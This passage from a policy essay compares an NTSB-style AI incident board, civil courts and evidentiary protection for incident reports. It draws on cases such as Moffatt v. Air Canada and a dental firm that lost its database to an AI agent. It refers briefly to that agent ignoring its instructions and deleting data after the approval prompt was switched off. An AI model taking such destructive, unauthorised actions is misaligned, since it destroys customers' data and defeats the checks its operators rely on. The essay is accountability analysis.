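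Developers will object that a board could expose their secrets. The NTSB can publish confidential commercial information when necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, but must give the company at least ten days' notice. An AI board could usually explain a cause without publishing the model's internal settings, but a cause that involved a working jailbreak would be harder to publish safely. Sharing material among the parties would also be awkward. In the PocketOS case, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could all have been parties, and each might have had to show the others records it normally keeps from them.

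An investigation as slow as the one in Spring, Texas, would be of limited use to customers, since the developer might have replaced the model several times before the board explained what was wrong with it. An AI board could instead issue preliminary reports, as the NTSB does. Within a month, it could publish what it had found in the logs and which model version was involved, and state that it had not determined the cause. Other customers could then remove administrator keys from their project folders without waiting for the final report.

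### What courts add

A board modelled on the NTSB could tell the dental firm why it lost its database but couldn't award it any money. The firm would need a settlement, an arbitrator or a court to get compensation.

In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. A judge can also order a company to keep records that it would normally delete. In May 2025, for example, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including some that users had deleted. A similar order could save the dental agent's session record if the firm sued before the record expired.

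Cross-examination is another advantage of courts. If the developer's engineer testified that the agent had worked as designed, the firm's lawyer could ask how many test runs had ended in a deletion and why the advertising showed customers relying on instruction files, and the engineer would have to answer under oath. The court's judgment would also bind the developer unless it was overturned on appeal.

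Courts are slow, and most civil cases settle before a judge or jury decides what happened. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial would, but it doesn't publicly establish what happened.

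A court also focuses on liability, even when another question matters more for safety. If the dental firm's contract barred all claims for lost data, a judge might dismiss the case without asking why the agent ignored its instructions. Public suits can be broader, as California's case against OpenAI is, but the judge still has to decide whether the company broke the law.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal decided a small claim in full. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which was to refuse the discount once the passenger had travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within 90 days, but the airline refused him the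 discount.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so its wording was not seriously in dispute. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

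The ruling came about 15 months after Moffatt bought the tickets, a shorter wait than for the NTSB's final report on Spring. Rivers worked from written evidence, without cross-examination. He never found out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because Air Canada supplied no information about how it worked and he didn't need any to award the money. Other airlines could learn from the case that they may have to pay for their chatbots' mistakes, but not how to prevent them.

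The dental firm's claim is harder because no screenshot could prove it, and the developer holds part of the evidence. The same tribunal could not have heard such a claim for more than C$5,000.

### Whether candid reports should be evidence

The U.S. Code bars both sides in a civil suit for damages from using any part of the NTSB's report on the accident. If the families of the men who died in Spring, Texas, had sued Tesla, the company could not have defended itself with the NTSB's finding that the driver was drunk and speeding. It would have had to prove this with the underlying evidence, such as the blood tests and the recorder data.

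In practice the line between a report and its evidence is less clear. Courts admit at most the factual portions of an NTSB report and exclude its opinion on probable cause, according to Cranfill Sumner's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court*. In the helicopter case *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, one side argued that facts from an NTSB investigation were admissible, but the judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. An expert in an AI case would be safer working directly from the logs rather than from a report.

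The bar covers only the board's report, not a developer's own analysis of an incident. Companies often try to protect their own analyses by having their lawyers commission them, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

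Supporters of protection argue that companies will otherwise avoid writing down what went wrong. Suppose a frank analysis would save a developer $200,000 by preventing later failures, but would add $5 million to what it had to pay if a customer sued and obtained the analysis. Writing it would save money on average only if the chance of such a suit was below 4 per cent. There is evidence that companies do avoid writing such analyses. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often stop investigators from writing a final report or recommending improvements. This leaves even the company's own engineers with less to learn from.

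IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without the penalties, a protected developer could file a misleading report at little risk.

Opponents can reply that, if the analysis is true, the extra $5 million is compensation the developer owes to people it harmed rather than a social loss, and secrecy lets the developer keep it. A small firm may have no other way to discover that the developer knew about the flaw. Protection can also encourage developers to put damaging facts into a protected report and then claim they are confidential. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, which is hard to achieve if victims can't see or use it.

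The argument for secrecy is also weaker when investigators can compel evidence. A board with subpoena power and a preserved session record can find out which command the agent sent without relying on the developer's goodwill. It relies on candour mainly for things that no log contains, such as why a manager postponed a test or why the approval prompt annoyed the dental engineer enough to switch it off.

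This suggests a law that keeps only interviews, the board's opinion on the cause and the developer's root-cause analysis out of damages suits, and leaves session records, settings, test results and earlier warnings fully available to the victims. The law should also specify that attaching a document to an incident report does not protect it. The dental firm would still have to pay an expert to interpret the records, and a developer's lawyers would still worry that a claimant could learn from a frank analysis which records to ask for.
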